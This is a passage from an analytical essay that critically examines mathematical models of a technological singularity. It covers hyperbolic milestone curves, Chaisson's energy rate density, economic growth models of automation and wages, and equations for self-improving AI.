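Bellina and colleagues then let the milestones themselves be the elements. The macrodevelopment rate, ρ, is dM/dt. It rises by a fixed proportion with each milestone, and milestones arrive at the rate ρ, so

dρ/dt = βρ²

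where β is the natural logarithm of 1 + α. This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again, and its solution is ρ = 1/(β(t* − t)). When they fitted the model to the data, α came out at 0.67 for the Modis–Kurzweil list and 0.84 for Panov's. In other words, each milestone raises the rate of further milestones by 67 or 84 per cent.

The original model moves forward in fixed time steps, so, like other discrete versions of hyperbolic growth, it stays finite at every date. The differential equation reaches infinity because part of a milestone speeds up the arrival of the rest, and near the end this feedback grows without limit. Bellina and colleagues calculated the next two milestones one at a time and got 2045 and 2065. Because the second falls after the continuous model's singularity in 2058, they conclude that the idea of a singularity does not apply to the discrete version.

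This illustration does not quite work, because its steps get shorter. Each step runs from one milestone to the next and lasts about two-thirds as long as the one before: 45 years, then 30, 20, 13, 9 and so on. Even infinitely many steps after the Internet would add up to only about 88 years, so they would still all fit before a definite date, though a later one. Bellina and colleagues do warn against extending the forecast far, and call even the 2065 date speculative.

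The dates also contain a mistake. Modis counted back from 2000, but they count the same numbers back from 2020, which puts the Internet in 2015. Moving every date twenty years earlier puts the singularity in about 2038 and the next two milestones in about 2025 and 2045. The 2025 date would fit Modis's decision to count AI, but one match is weak support when the model's other dates vary so much.

Calculations from essentially the same events on Panov's list give different dates for the singularity. Panov got 2004, Bellina and colleagues got 2016, and Korotayev got 2027. Bellina and colleagues stress that the result depends on where the data end. They cite the 1960 population paper's example of Charlemagne and Napoleon, but mistake its margins of error for distances into the future. Their own margin for the Modis–Kurzweil list is about 18 years either way, so the date would be uncertain by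 a generation even if the model were correct.

In one of Bellina and colleagues' examples, people do the combining. US patents carry codes for the technologies an invention uses, so they record which existing technologies inventors put together. The number of patents has grown exponentially, with no singularity, and the model reproduces this because the number of codes grew only steadily. By the model's estimate, it now takes about 821 patents to produce one new code, so most inventions do not add a new building block. In the milestone model, every result becomes a building block at once, which drives the rate to infinity. It is unclear what it would mean to combine milestones such as the first flowering plants and the fall of Rome. Bellina and colleagues chose this version of the model because they knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones.

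### The curve and the people who drew up the list

The most serious objection is that the apparent acceleration may reflect how people choose milestones rather than how history unfolded. They know more about recent events and care more about them, so they may divide the recent past more finely. The essay *2006* raised this possibility about a similar set of dates.

Suppose someone lists events from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago, and keeps halving the distance from the present. The gap after each event is half its distance from the present, so the rate of events is 2 divided by the number of years before the present. That is a hyperbola with a constant of 2 and a singularity on the day the person writes the list. The Modis–Kurzweil curve has a constant of 2.054 and a singularity 29 years after the year from which Modis counted. Someone who gave equal attention to each halving of the past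 would therefore produce almost the same curve, regardless of what had happened.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks, for a related reason. Korotayev (2023), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, applied a similar method to the phases of the early universe, which lengthen after the Big Bang. He found a reversed hyperbola, 0.549 divided by the time since the Big Bang, with a fit of 99.9996 per cent. But most of these phases are many times longer than everything before them. Such a phase starts at almost zero, so its length nearly equals the time at which it ends, and its midpoint is about half of that. One divided by the length is therefore about 0.5 divided by the midpoint, whatever happened in the phase, so the near-perfect fit is mostly a result of arithmetic. The milestone lists are less extreme, but they also span so many orders of magnitude that an error of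 a third in a gap barely changes the fit.

Korotayev had his own doubts about the lists, and many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events. He changed his mind because the lists were independent. When he compared their references, he found no sources in common. Modis relied on Western works in English, and 18 of Panov's 30 references were by Russian scientists. Only the origin of life has about the same name and date in both lists, and they have little in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Yet the two curves are nearly identical, and neither man had tried to fit a hyperbola of this kind.

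This reply shows that neither author copied the other and makes one man's quirks an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. Both were physicists writing at the start of the twenty-first century, and both relied on scholars who also knew more about recent times than about earlier ones. The differences between the lists can even count against Korotayev's argument. Two largely different sets of events could give the same curve because history follows a law that any good sample reveals, or because any list that thins out towards the past gives such a curve. Testing which explanation is right would require fixing the criteria for a milestone in advance and applying them equally to every period.

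Selection bias casts doubt on the exact shape of the acceleration, and the singularity date depends on that shape. It gives no reason to deny that technology changes faster today than it did in the Stone Age.

### Removing the humans

The appearance of *Homo sapiens* and the events that follow it account for 15 of the 27 events in the Modis–Kurzweil list. These 15 fall within the last 555,000 years of a series that covers 10 billion years, or less than 0.006 per cent of the time.

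Without these fifteen events, the list would end with the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, and the curve would no longer place the singularity in this century. If we keep the constant of 2.054, the last remaining gap, from the split between humans and chimpanzees to those tools, puts the singularity about 860,000 years in the future. The gap before that puts it about seven million years in the future. Removing the other twelve events has much less effect. Modis reports that his fit would hardly change if he dropped everything before humans. The date therefore comes from human history, and the billions of years before it mainly make the curve look like a law of nature.

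The human entries include things that people did (agriculture and writing), an event that happened to them (the fall of Rome), and a biological change (the differentiation of human DNA). The curve counts each as one milestone, regardless of who was responsible or whether anyone intended the result.

Korotayev does give people a role, at least in the later part of the series. He cites a calculation by Alexey Fomin that world population grew by a factor of roughly 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. If so, the rate of milestones should be proportional to the population, and he finds a correlation of 0.997 between the two. Like Kremer, he explains this by saying that a larger population has more inventors, whose breakthroughs allow it to grow further. This is a reasonable account of agriculture and the steam engine, but the same formula also fits the billions of years before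 there were inventors. Either a different mechanism drove the earlier acceleration and happened to produce the same curve, or the curve does not depend on inventors at all.

Humans also decide what counts as a milestone, and Modis openly accepts this. He calls the universe of his study "anthropic" because it ignores any complexity that developed elsewhere, and he argues that the human point of view is in a way the only one that matters. That choice is defensible for a history written by and for people, but it fits badly with the claim that the curve measures the complexity of the universe.

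The same standpoint becomes awkward when the list continues into the future. The Nobel laureate biochemist Paul Boyer, one of Modis's thirteen sources, added two future milestones without dates. The first was that human activities devastate species and the environment, and the second was "Humans disappear; geological forces and evolution continue." Modis notes that his logistic curve would place them in 2033 and 2078. He also suggests more optimistic milestones for those dates, first a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and bioengineering, perhaps with a mission to Mars, and then teleportation or the creation of life. The curve fits either pair equally well because it uses only the dates. It would also place further milestones in 2146 and 2270, when, in Boyer's version, no humans would be left to judge whether they had happened.

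## Humans as energy flows: Chaisson's measure of cosmic complexity

A milestone list depends on someone's judgement about which events matter. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson wanted to trace the same history with a quantity that anyone could measure. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (Chaisson, 2014) ranks galaxies, stars, planets, living things, societies and machines by the energy that flows through each gram, which it uses as a measure of complexity. People appear in the ranking as bodies, as brains and as a society, all of which rank below jet aircraft.

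### Energy per second per gram

Chaisson calls his measure energy rate density and writes it as Φₘ. It is the energy passing through a system per second, divided by the system's mass:

Φₘ = P/m

where P is the energy flow in ergs per second and m is the mass in grams. An erg is a ten-millionth of a joule, so one watt per kilogram equals 10,000 ergs per second per gram.

Chaisson starts from thermodynamics. The total disorder of the universe must increase, but a system can become more ordered if energy flows through it and it sheds waste heat into its surroundings. Without that flow, the order is lost, as when a star stops fusing atoms and collapses or a person stops eating and dies. Total energy flow would rank any star above any flower, and Chaisson takes it for granted that living things are more complex than lifeless ones, so he divides energy flow by mass. The Sun gives off 4 × 10³³ ergs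 a second but has a mass of 2 × 10³³ grams, so only 2 ergs a second pass through each gram.

He also thinks the rival measures do worse. By gene count, for example, humans (about 22,300) rank far below apples (about 57,000), and the lungfish genome is about forty times as long as ours.

To work out the figure for a person, take a body of 70 kilograms that uses about 100 watts at rest:

100 watts = 100 joules per second = 1,000,000,000 ergs per second

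70 kilograms = 70,000 grams

Φₘ = 1,000,000,000/70,000 ≈ 14,000 ergs per second per gram

Gram for gram, about 7,000 times as much energy flows through a resting person as through the Sun. Chaisson's own figures are 12,000 for someone fasting and lying still and 20,000 for an ordinary day.

For society, Chaisson divides all the energy people use, about 19 trillion watts, among 7.3 billion people. That comes to 2,600 watts each, 26 times what the resting body needs. Dividing this by the same body mass of 70 kilograms would give about 370,000 ergs per second per gram. He gets 500,000, which implies an average body mass of about 52 kilograms.

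| System | Ergs per second per gram | What Chaisson divides by what |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.1 | Its light, by its mass including dark matter |
| Sun | 2 | Its light, by its mass |
| Earth | 75 | Absorbed sunlight, by the mass of the lower air and upper ocean |
| Plants (average) | 900 | Energy captured from sunlight, by living mass |
| Reptiles | 3,000 | Energy used at rest, by body mass |
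| Human body | 20,000 | A day's food, by body mass |
| Mammals (average) | 40,000 | Energy used at rest, by body mass |
| Birds in flight | 90,000 | Energy used in flight, by body mass |
| Human brain | 150,000 | 20 watts, by 1.35 kilograms |
| Laptop | 280,000 | 60 watts, by 2.2 kilograms |
| World society | 500,000 | All energy people use, by the mass of the people alone |
| Car | 900,000 | Full engine power, by the car's mass |
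| Boeing 747 | 27,000,000 | Full engine power, by the aircraft's mass |

Broadly, the later a kind of system appeared, the higher its figure. The figure also rises within human history, from 40,000 for hunter-gatherers to 100,000 for early farmers, 300,000 for the first industrial societies and 2 million for the heaviest energy users today.

### One singularity among many

Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, applies the measure to the technological singularity. He uses "singularity" for any major evolutionary milestone, so for him the universe has had many. His examples include the first stars, the origin of life, the first many-celled organisms and the birth of language. He counts the coming encounter between humans and machines as another, and thinks it is unlikely to be more fundamental than the earlier ones, although it seems momentous to people because it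 affects them.

Chaisson declines to predict whether humans will merge with machines or be overwhelmed by them, because the data cannot show which will happen and chance makes evolution unpredictable. But he raises a third possibility, that humans and machines will become more alike while coexisting. He points out that galaxies did not disappear when stars formed, and that plants and animals live alongside each other.

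However, a single species can die out even when the broad category it belongs to survives. Plants and animals both still exist, but most species of each have gone extinct, and Chaisson himself writes that evolution has few winners and mostly losers. His examples show that a new kind of system need not eliminate an older kind, but not that any particular member of the older kind is safe.

Chaisson's claim that the rise of machines is no more fundamental than other transitions also does not follow from his measure. Going from Earth's air and ocean to plants raises the measure about twelvefold, while going from a human body to a Boeing 747 raises it more than a thousandfold. If the size of the jump showed how fundamental a transition was, the rise of machines would be far more fundamental than the rise of plants. Chaisson's view may still be right, but it rests on his general conviction that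 humans have no special place in nature.

He also concludes that the singularity is near, because the figures for machines are rising faster than those for society and some machines already exceed the human brain. But by his own figures, a machine had exceeded the brain by 1899, and nobody dates the singularity to that year. The Otto engine of 1878 scored 40,000, above the human body, and the Daimler engine of 1899 scored 220,000, above the brain. The Wright brothers' engine of 1903 scored about a million, above today's world society.

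Chaisson also describes the straight lines on the graph behind this conclusion as exponential growth, but the graph has logarithmic scales for both energy and time, so a straight line represents a power law. His figures for society nearly double each time the distance from the present shrinks tenfold, so a line through them becomes infinite at whatever date is taken as the present. As with the milestone curves, counting back from the present can produce this apparent singularity.

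In *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014), Chaisson repeats the argument and asks whether people should halt the growth of machines. He answers that they should not and could not, given the natural rise of the curves. This doesn't follow, because the curves record what engineers built and customers bought, and a record of past choices cannot show that people could not have chosen otherwise or that they should keep choosing the same way.

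Elsewhere in the same paper, Chaisson treats people as able to choose which energy they use, although in his account of machines they follow a curve they don't control. If the use of non-renewable energy grows by 2 per cent a year, it doubles every 35 years. After eight doublings, about 280 years, civilisation would release around 4,800 trillion watts of heat, 4 per cent of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. He estimates that this would warm the surface by 3°C even without greenhouse gases. He recommends switching to sunlight and wind, which add no extra heat.

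### Is it complexity?

In a comment printed after Chaisson's 2012 chapter, Modis called energy rate density the best attempt he had seen at rigorously quantifying complexity. But he objected that nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin, or that a jet engine is a thousand times as complex as a mammal. The first ratio should be four, since Chaisson gives 200,000 for cycling and 50,000 for playing the violin. The objection still holds, especially since cutting down a tree, at 80,000, also rates higher than playing the violin.

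The measure gives worse results for simpler objects. A 3-kilowatt electric kettle weighs less than 3 kilograms with water in it, so it scores more than 10 million while heating, over sixty times as much as a human brain. Within the body, Chaisson finds that the heart and the digestive tract score about the same as the brain. He accepts that they are similarly complex because nobody can live without them, but an organ can be vital without being intricate. He also reports that an infant's brain scores several times higher than an adult's, because building a brain takes more energy than maintaining one. The measure therefore implies that people's brains become simpler as they learn to talk, which would be an odd conclusion.

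The measure also penalises efficiency. A chip that does the same calculations on half the power, at the same weight, gets half the score. The scores Chaisson lists for computers do not show the progress most people would expect. The Cray-1 supercomputer of the 1970s scores 320,000, a desktop machine from 1990 scores 200,000 and a much later MacBook scores 280,000.

Chaisson answers some of these objections. He expects outliers, and says that the ranges for whole categories matter more than the exact value for a particular bird or device. Some historians regard the complexity of machines as artificial and therefore different in kind, but he replies that humans and the things they make are part of nature. He accepts that a jet may be a hundred times more complex than "a thinking mammalian being", because it can fly and calculate in ways that no mammal can. He also insists that a high score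 does not mean intelligence.

These replies address wounded human pride better than they address the counterexample of the kettle. People design kettles, heaters and engines to put a lot of energy through a small mass, so these devices are not rare exceptions to a trend. If energy flow tracked intricacy, they would be unusually intricate, but many are very simple.

Part of the difficulty is that *Energy Flows in Low-Entropy Complex Systems* (2015) defines complexity in more than one way. It first means the intricacy and variety of a system's interacting parts, and then, in practice, either the information needed to describe the system or the rate at which energy flows through a given mass. Energy rate density measures complexity by definition only in the last sense. To show that it also tracks intricacy, someone would need to measure intricacy separately and check that the two agree. The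 paper more cautiously calls energy rate density a potentially useful metric "or proxy for it", and proxy seems the fairest reading. A proxy can separate stars from plants and plants from mammals but still be useless for comparing a brain with a jet engine.

### Whose energy, and whose mass

The comparison between people and machines also depends on what Chaisson counts. His figure for society includes all the energy used by power stations, factories and vehicles, but only the mass of human bodies. He defends this by saying he also leaves out clothes when he weighs a person, and the body when he weighs a brain. But for the brain he leaves out the body's energy as well as its mass, while for society he leaves out only the machines' mass. He then counts much of the same energy again when he scores the machines.

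Suppose each person's share of all buildings, roads and vehicles weighed only as much as one 1.6-tonne car. Including that mass would cut the figure for society from 500,000 to about 16,000, close to that of a person at rest. Chaisson takes society's high score as evidence that a group is more complex than its members, but it could equally reflect the energy used by people's engines.

Machines get a further advantage because the table compares them at full power with people on an ordinary day. Chaisson warns against this when he compares animals, since a running horse uses far more energy than a resting one. A car that burns five litres of petrol a day averages about 12,000 over 24 hours, the same as a person lying still. Chaisson puts endurance athletes at up to 500,000, more than half the figure for a car at full throttle. Any fair comparison would still put the jet well ahead of people,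 but not the car.

A computer's score also depends on which parts are counted. A processor that drew 50 watts and weighed 10 grams would score 50 million, above a Boeing 747, while the laptop around it scores 280,000. The laptop outscores the brain by a factor of two, and the processor alone would outscore it by a factor of several hundred.

### Higher in the ranking

Even a perfect measure of complexity would not show that higher systems replace lower ones. Animals score higher than plants but cannot live without them. Chaisson's idea of selection doesn't require replacement either. He thinks each kind of system has its own workable range of energy flow, below which it starves and above which it breaks down. Selection, in his view, eliminates systems that stray outside their range. A human body at 20,000 is within its range, even though a jet scores higher. He adds that simpler systems usually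 survive best, as the abundance of microbes suggests.

In his 2012 chapter, Chaisson calls it inevitable that new forms of complexity will "supplant humanity as the most complex system known". He softened this in 2014, saying that some perhaps eventually would. Taken literally, this means that humans will no longer be the most complex system known, which need not harm them. Machines might still take energy or land that people need, but that depends on the total supply and who controls it, and his measure of energy flow per gram includes neither.

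The ranking also doesn't distinguish new systems that contain older ones from those that only developed from older ones. Stars are parts of a galaxy but only made the heavy elements in planets, and the ranking counts both pairs simply as steps upwards. In *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, Panov, LePoire and colleagues make this distinction central to their account of what follows the present era of evolution.

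Chaisson gives humans an active part in his written account but not in his measure of complexity. He says nature could not have produced machines without them, and he describes manufacturers trying out new features, keeping the ones that work and passing on what they learn. The measure includes none of this because it is calculated only from power and mass. He notes that blood flow in an idle brain is at most 10 per cent lower than in a busy one, so the brain of an engineer designing a jet engine scores nearly the same as that of a passenger daydreaming.

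## Humans as workers and consumers: models of explosive economic growth

Unlike Chaisson's measure, economists' models of long-run growth take account of what people do, including inventing things. People also work, eat, save and have children, and the models include most of this. We can therefore ask which of these activities a machine could take over, and how that would affect growth and wages.

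### More people, more ideas, more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, derived hyperbolic growth from a few assumptions about ordinary human behaviour. He started with production:

Y = Ap^α

where Y is output, A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number between 0 and 1. The amount of land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Income per person is A/p^(1−α), which falls as the population rises.

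Kremer then assumed, like Malthus, that population grows when people are better off and shrinks when they are worse off. It settles where income equals some level ȳ at which births and deaths balance:

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

He generously estimates that 1 − α, the share of output that goes to landowners, is about a third. At that value, doubling the level of technology lets the same land support eight times as many people.

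The last assumption concerns ideas. Everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and an invention costs no more to make if a million people use it than if ten do. Technology therefore grows faster when there are more people:

dA/dt = gpA

where g is the research productivity of one person. By the population equation, p grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A in percentage terms, and A grows at the rate gp. Putting the two together gives

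dp/dt = (g/(1 − α))p²

This is the equation dx/dt = kx² again, and its solution is the hyperbola C/(t* − t), with C = (1 − α)/g. Kremer's estimates make C about 190 billion person-years, close to the 1960 figure. Von Foerster's group had attributed the curve to cooperation, but people in Kremer's model don't need to form coalitions as long as they copy one another's inventions.

Kremer also considered a model in which technological growth depends on the existing level of technology but not on the number of inventors. This model could produce the same population curve, but only if doubling the level of technology made it grow eight times as fast. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase by anything close to that much. Kremer found further support for the role of population in societies that had no contact with one another. Those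 with more land, and therefore more people to begin with, had faster technological change. This is better evidence that inventors matter than the fit of the population curve, which has several other equally good explanations.

### Richer people, fewer children

In the simple model, population adjusts instantly to any improvement in technology. Kremer dropped this assumption in a fuller version because there is a limit to how fast people can multiply. As the population grows, inventions arrive faster, until births can't keep up and income per person rises. Higher incomes eventually lead to smaller families, for which Kremer lists several possible reasons, including longer education and the rising value of parents' time, especially women's. The acceleration therefore ends because it raises incomes. Kapitza's equation also includes a slowdown, but doesn't explain it in this way.

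The fuller version has a gloomier consequence for a world with few births. It lets earlier inventions affect the next ones less strongly:

dA/dt = gp^ψA^φ

where ψ measures how much extra researchers help and φ how much existing technology helps. If φ is below 1 and population grows at a steady rate n, technology eventually grows at the rate ψn/(1 − φ). Kremer's rough values for the modern period are 1.2 for ψ and 0.4 for φ, which makes technology grow twice as fast as population. If the population stops growing, so eventually does progress.

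Output still rises today, but since the demographic transition, higher output no longer leads people to have more children. They can still use it to build more machines, whose numbers don't depend on birth rates. If machines could do research, extra output would fund more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output further. This would restore the feedback loop that once depended on population growth.

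In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) estimated when the growth of the whole economy might explode. He used gross world product, the value of the world's yearly output, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his equation, growth can speed up as the economy gets larger, but random shocks also push it off course with lasting effects, much as plagues and wars have done. He fitted the equation to this record and calculated how likely output was to become infinite by any given date. Starting from 2019, the median date was 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. Starting from 10,000 BCE, it was 1527, which suggests how far random shocks can shift the date in his model.

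Some evidence already counted against the estimate in 2020. Growth since 1990 had been slower and steadier than the equation predicted. Most people before 1800 also lived near subsistence, so the early part of the series is mostly population multiplied by an income of around $400 a year. Much of the evidence for acceleration therefore comes from a period when higher output still led to population growth.

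Roodman explains the mechanism with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology. Output is technology times the other inputs, and in each generation every input grows by as many units as the economy produces. Output rises from 1 to 4, then to 36, then to 1,764. If technology stays at 1, output only doubles each generation. Labour in this example grows with output, but human labour no longer does. Roodman considers AI the most plausible route to another explosion, and AI could supply the missing labour. He also found that an explosion can turn into a collapse if production uses up natural resources.

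### The tasks left to people

Machines may be able to do some of the work in the loop but not all of it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat the economy as a long list of tasks, some of which machines can do. What happens then depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is below 1, tasks are poor substitutes, and the scarcest ones hold back all the rest. Suppose it is one half, and technology is otherwise constant. Their production function then becomes

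1/Y = m²/K + (1 − m)²/L

where m is the share of tasks that machines do, K is the quantity of machines and L is the number of workers. Let machines become unlimited, so that the first term vanishes. Output is then L/(1 − m)².

| Share of tasks machines do | Largest possible output, if people working alone produce 1 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | 100 |
| 99% | 10,000 |
| 100% | no limit |

These gains are large, partly because people who leave the automated tasks can move into the remaining ones. But even with infinitely many machines, output stays finite until every task is automated. The remaining human work also becomes very valuable. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero, but labour still earns around two-thirds of all income.

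A finite-time singularity is easier to get if the elasticity is exactly 1. Let a be the share of tasks in making goods that machines do, and b their share of tasks in research. If a 1 per cent improvement in technology raises output by 1 per cent, the condition is

b/((1 − a)(1 − φ)) > 1

where φ again measures how much existing technology helps research. Take the case where machines do half the tasks in each sector and φ is 0.5. The left side is 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5), or 2, and output becomes infinite at a finite date even though people still do half the work. If ideas get harder to find, so that φ is −1, the left side is only 0.5 and there is no singularity. Machines would then have to do more than two-thirds of the tasks in both sectors. (The published proof of this result contained a wrong step. Philip Trammell supplied a correct proof, and Charles Jones's annotated copy of the chapter also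 links to one by ChatGPT.)

The case for a singularity in which people still work therefore depends on tasks being fairly good substitutes for one another, but Aghion and colleagues think poor substitutes are the more natural assumption. They add that even full automation might not be enough. If good ideas are running out, better researchers, human or not, "would not change what is in the pond". Physical limits also constrain some essential processes, such as power generation. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster after the Second World War, but economic growth did not accelerate.

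Jones and Tonetti (2026) quantify these weak links in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a draft whose figures may change. They estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, they would have lost 87 per cent of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have helped little. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to judge which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call heroic. In the model, if AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only once the last weak links are eliminated.

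In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives an example of a weak link: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era but to add only modestly to growth for a decade or two.

Some writers doubt that people will remain a bottleneck for so long. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, but expects at least 30 per cent, believing that automation will come earlier than they assume. The historical data show how quickly firms automated tasks with earlier machines, so they can't settle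 the dispute over whether AI will automate the remaining tasks much faster.

### When nobody would be missed

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from the last row of the table, where machines can do everything. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do every kind of economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing power (compute). For physical work, compute also includes the energy to run the machines. Because compute is scarce, leaving some jobs to people may still make sense.

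Which jobs those are depends on whether the work is bottleneck or supplementary. Output can't grow without limit unless the amount of bottleneck work, or the value of an extra unit of it, does too. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, feeding people, science and national security. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level, without becoming ever more valuable, while the economy grows. His suggested examples are hospitality, arts and crafts, judicial work and perhaps academic economics.

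In the long run, compute does at least part of every bottleneck task. Suppose only people did one of these tasks. Compute would keep growing while the number of people would not, so work on this task would become increasingly scarce relative to work on the others. Eventually it would be valuable enough to justify assigning compute to it. People can still do the task, but their number no longer limits output.

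If all work is bottleneck work, output then approaches

Y = A(Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's compute, H is the compute it would take to replace all the workers, and A is now the output from one unit of compute. Before AGI, people and machines needed each other. In this equation they simply add up, and a worker's wage is what the replacement compute would produce:

wage = A × compute needed to replace the worker

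When workers can do several tasks, their wage depends on the task that would take the most compute to automate. Suppose a unit of compute produces $2,000 worth of goods a year and replacing a nurse takes 30 units. The nurse then earns $60,000 a year. If the workforce is a hundred such nurses, equivalent to 3,000 units, and the economy also has 3,000 units of compute, labour earns half of all income. With 297,000 units of compute, the economy is fifty times as large and labour's share falls to 1 per cent, but each nurse still earns $60,000.

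The labour share therefore tends to zero without any fall in wages. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and 10⁵⁴ for all the computers the economy might one day have. Eight billion brains would total about 10²⁸, a negligible fraction of that. The estimate for computers is extremely speculative, but the conclusion would hold even if they had only a hundred times the computing power of all human brains.

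Pay for supplementary work is also capped, because firms would automate the work if it paid more than the cost of the compute to replace it. Restrepo raises the possibility that much of today's work won't be automated because it isn't important enough, but this depends on how much of that work turns out to be supplementary. In its coverage of the paper, *Fortune* (2026) omitted this condition and reported him as arguing that most human work won't be automated.

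Restrepo also argues that total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. If they didn't, a group of workers could raise the economy's output by moving to a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. No such gain can exist in an efficient economy. The argument doesn't rule out lower wages for particular workers. If compute limits automation, wages adjust gradually as people move between tasks. If the obstacle is knowing how to automate a job, wages can change abruptly, and a group's wages drop suddenly when machines become able to do the last task that only that group could do.

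### Compute that grows by itself

Restrepo says his model leads to no singularity, even when AI does all the research. In that version, technology multiplies output, and a positive number h sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows at rate g, output grows at g(1 + 1/h). For example, if compute grows at 20 per cent a year and h is 2, output grows at 30 per cent. Technology grows at 10 per cent, and the equations imply that production workers' wages do too, although their share of income still tends to zero.

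But he assumes that compute grows exponentially for reasons outside the model. Suppose instead that the economy buys compute at a constant price with a fixed fraction of its output. Once human labour is a negligible part of the total,

dQ/dt is proportional to ZQ

dZ/dt is proportional to QZ^(1−h)

Dividing one equation by the other shows that Q eventually becomes proportional to Z^(1+h). Substituting this into the second equation makes dZ/dt proportional to Z², whatever the value of h. This is Kremer's equation with technology in place of population, so Z becomes infinite at a finite date. The absence of a singularity therefore comes from the assumption about compute, not from full automation.

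Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also object, in their formal reply *Discussion*, that Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, but they worry that it will be too slow. Yearly gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 per cent around the turn of the century to 4 per cent in 2015–18. They also cite ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which the best AI score was then 16 per cent, as a sign that some tasks might need vastly more compute. That example is now out of date, because later models scored far above 16 per cent. The slowdown in chips is harder to dismiss, because the calculation above assumes that compute has a constant price, and chips also need minerals and energy.

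Thompson and colleagues are less sure than Restrepo that workers gain. Restrepo compares the AGI economy with one that has no automation, but today's workers already live with a good deal of it, and wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. His guarantee that workers gain also holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If machines and people compete for land or energy, a zone without AGI would have to bid for those resources too.

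### Owners and customers

In an economy where labour earns almost none of the total income, most people's living standards depend on what they own or receive from others. Restrepo responds to the problem of scarce land by arguing that income from everything except compute would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor". The model does not establish this shared ownership, because the equation Y = A(Q + H) is the same whether the compute belongs to everybody, to a few shareholders or to the machines themselves.

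Aghion and colleagues divide output into consumption and investment without needing to specify who consumes. Restrepo works out how much compute should go to science by maximising the welfare of a society that discounts the future, and assumes that this society is human and that its preferences decide the matter. Roodman, by contrast, writes that if AI does the economic accounting a century from now, it may count the welfare of artificial minds, which would presumably far outnumber people.

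Thompson and colleagues mention sport as one kind of work that compute might never replace. People watch it to see human struggle and achievement, so a robot athlete would be a different product. Restrepo doubts that such preferences would last once machines are good enough, and asks whether parents would refuse a sick child better treatment because it lacked a human touch. He is probably right about medicine, but less obviously right about football. Even in football, athletes' jobs depend on spectators who want to watch humans and can afford tickets, and whether they can afford them depends on who owns the compute.

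Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, read Restrepo's paper as a formal version of an old argument that an AGI would keep humans around because trading with them is useful. Restrepo's model supports the claim that human work keeps some value while compute is scarce, but only in a market where people own their labour and nobody can simply take what they have.

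These models describe people's roles far more specifically than a head count or a list of milestones does. They identify human contributions one at a time, and Restrepo's gives a definite condition under which work stops mattering for growth. They cover power in much less detail. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI firms could gain overwhelming political influence, and that workers might then not receive even the wages the model assigns them. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and sharing the returns. Either would need a government able to make the owners pay. After AGI, workers would also lose the leverage they now have from striking. Restrepo observes that if half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but that after AGI it would not.

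## Humans as engineers: equations for AI that improves itself

Models of economic growth treat research as one kind of work among many. Narrower models cover only the research that improves AI, which engineers do with growing help from AI. These models express Good's intelligence explosion as equations, with one term for the engineers and another for the machines. Removing the engineers' term shows which of a model's results depend on the engineers.

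### Who does the engineering

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which machine intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Whether a weak singularity has happened depends on how one measures intelligence. Kendiukhov models the strong version because infinite intelligence exceeds any threshold. Like Johansen and Sornette, he takes the infinity to mark a change of regime.

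Let A be the level of AI and I the intelligence of the engineer who improves it. While the engineer is human, I is constant, and

dA/dt = kIA

where k is a constant. Growth is exponential. When A reaches I, it becomes more efficient to let AI do the engineering, so A takes the place of I:

dA/dt = kA²

This is the equation for hyperbolic growth again.

To get a date, Kendiukhov measured A by processor performance, which he took to double every 18 months. From rough estimates of the brain's computing power, he assumed that human engineers were 100 times ahead of AI. On these assumptions, AI would catch up with its engineers in ten years, and A would reach infinity 2.2 years later, around 2030. He considered this date a lower bound, partly because a computer with the processing power of a brain need not be as intelligent as one.

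The date depends far more on the growth rate than on assumptions about the brain. If engineers were 1,000 times ahead instead of 100, the date would move by only five years. But replacing Kendiukhov's 59 per cent a year with the 4 per cent that Thompson and colleagues cite for 2015–18 gives a date of about 2160 in the same equations. Neither date is very reliable, because AI capability also improves through better algorithms and larger clusters of chips.

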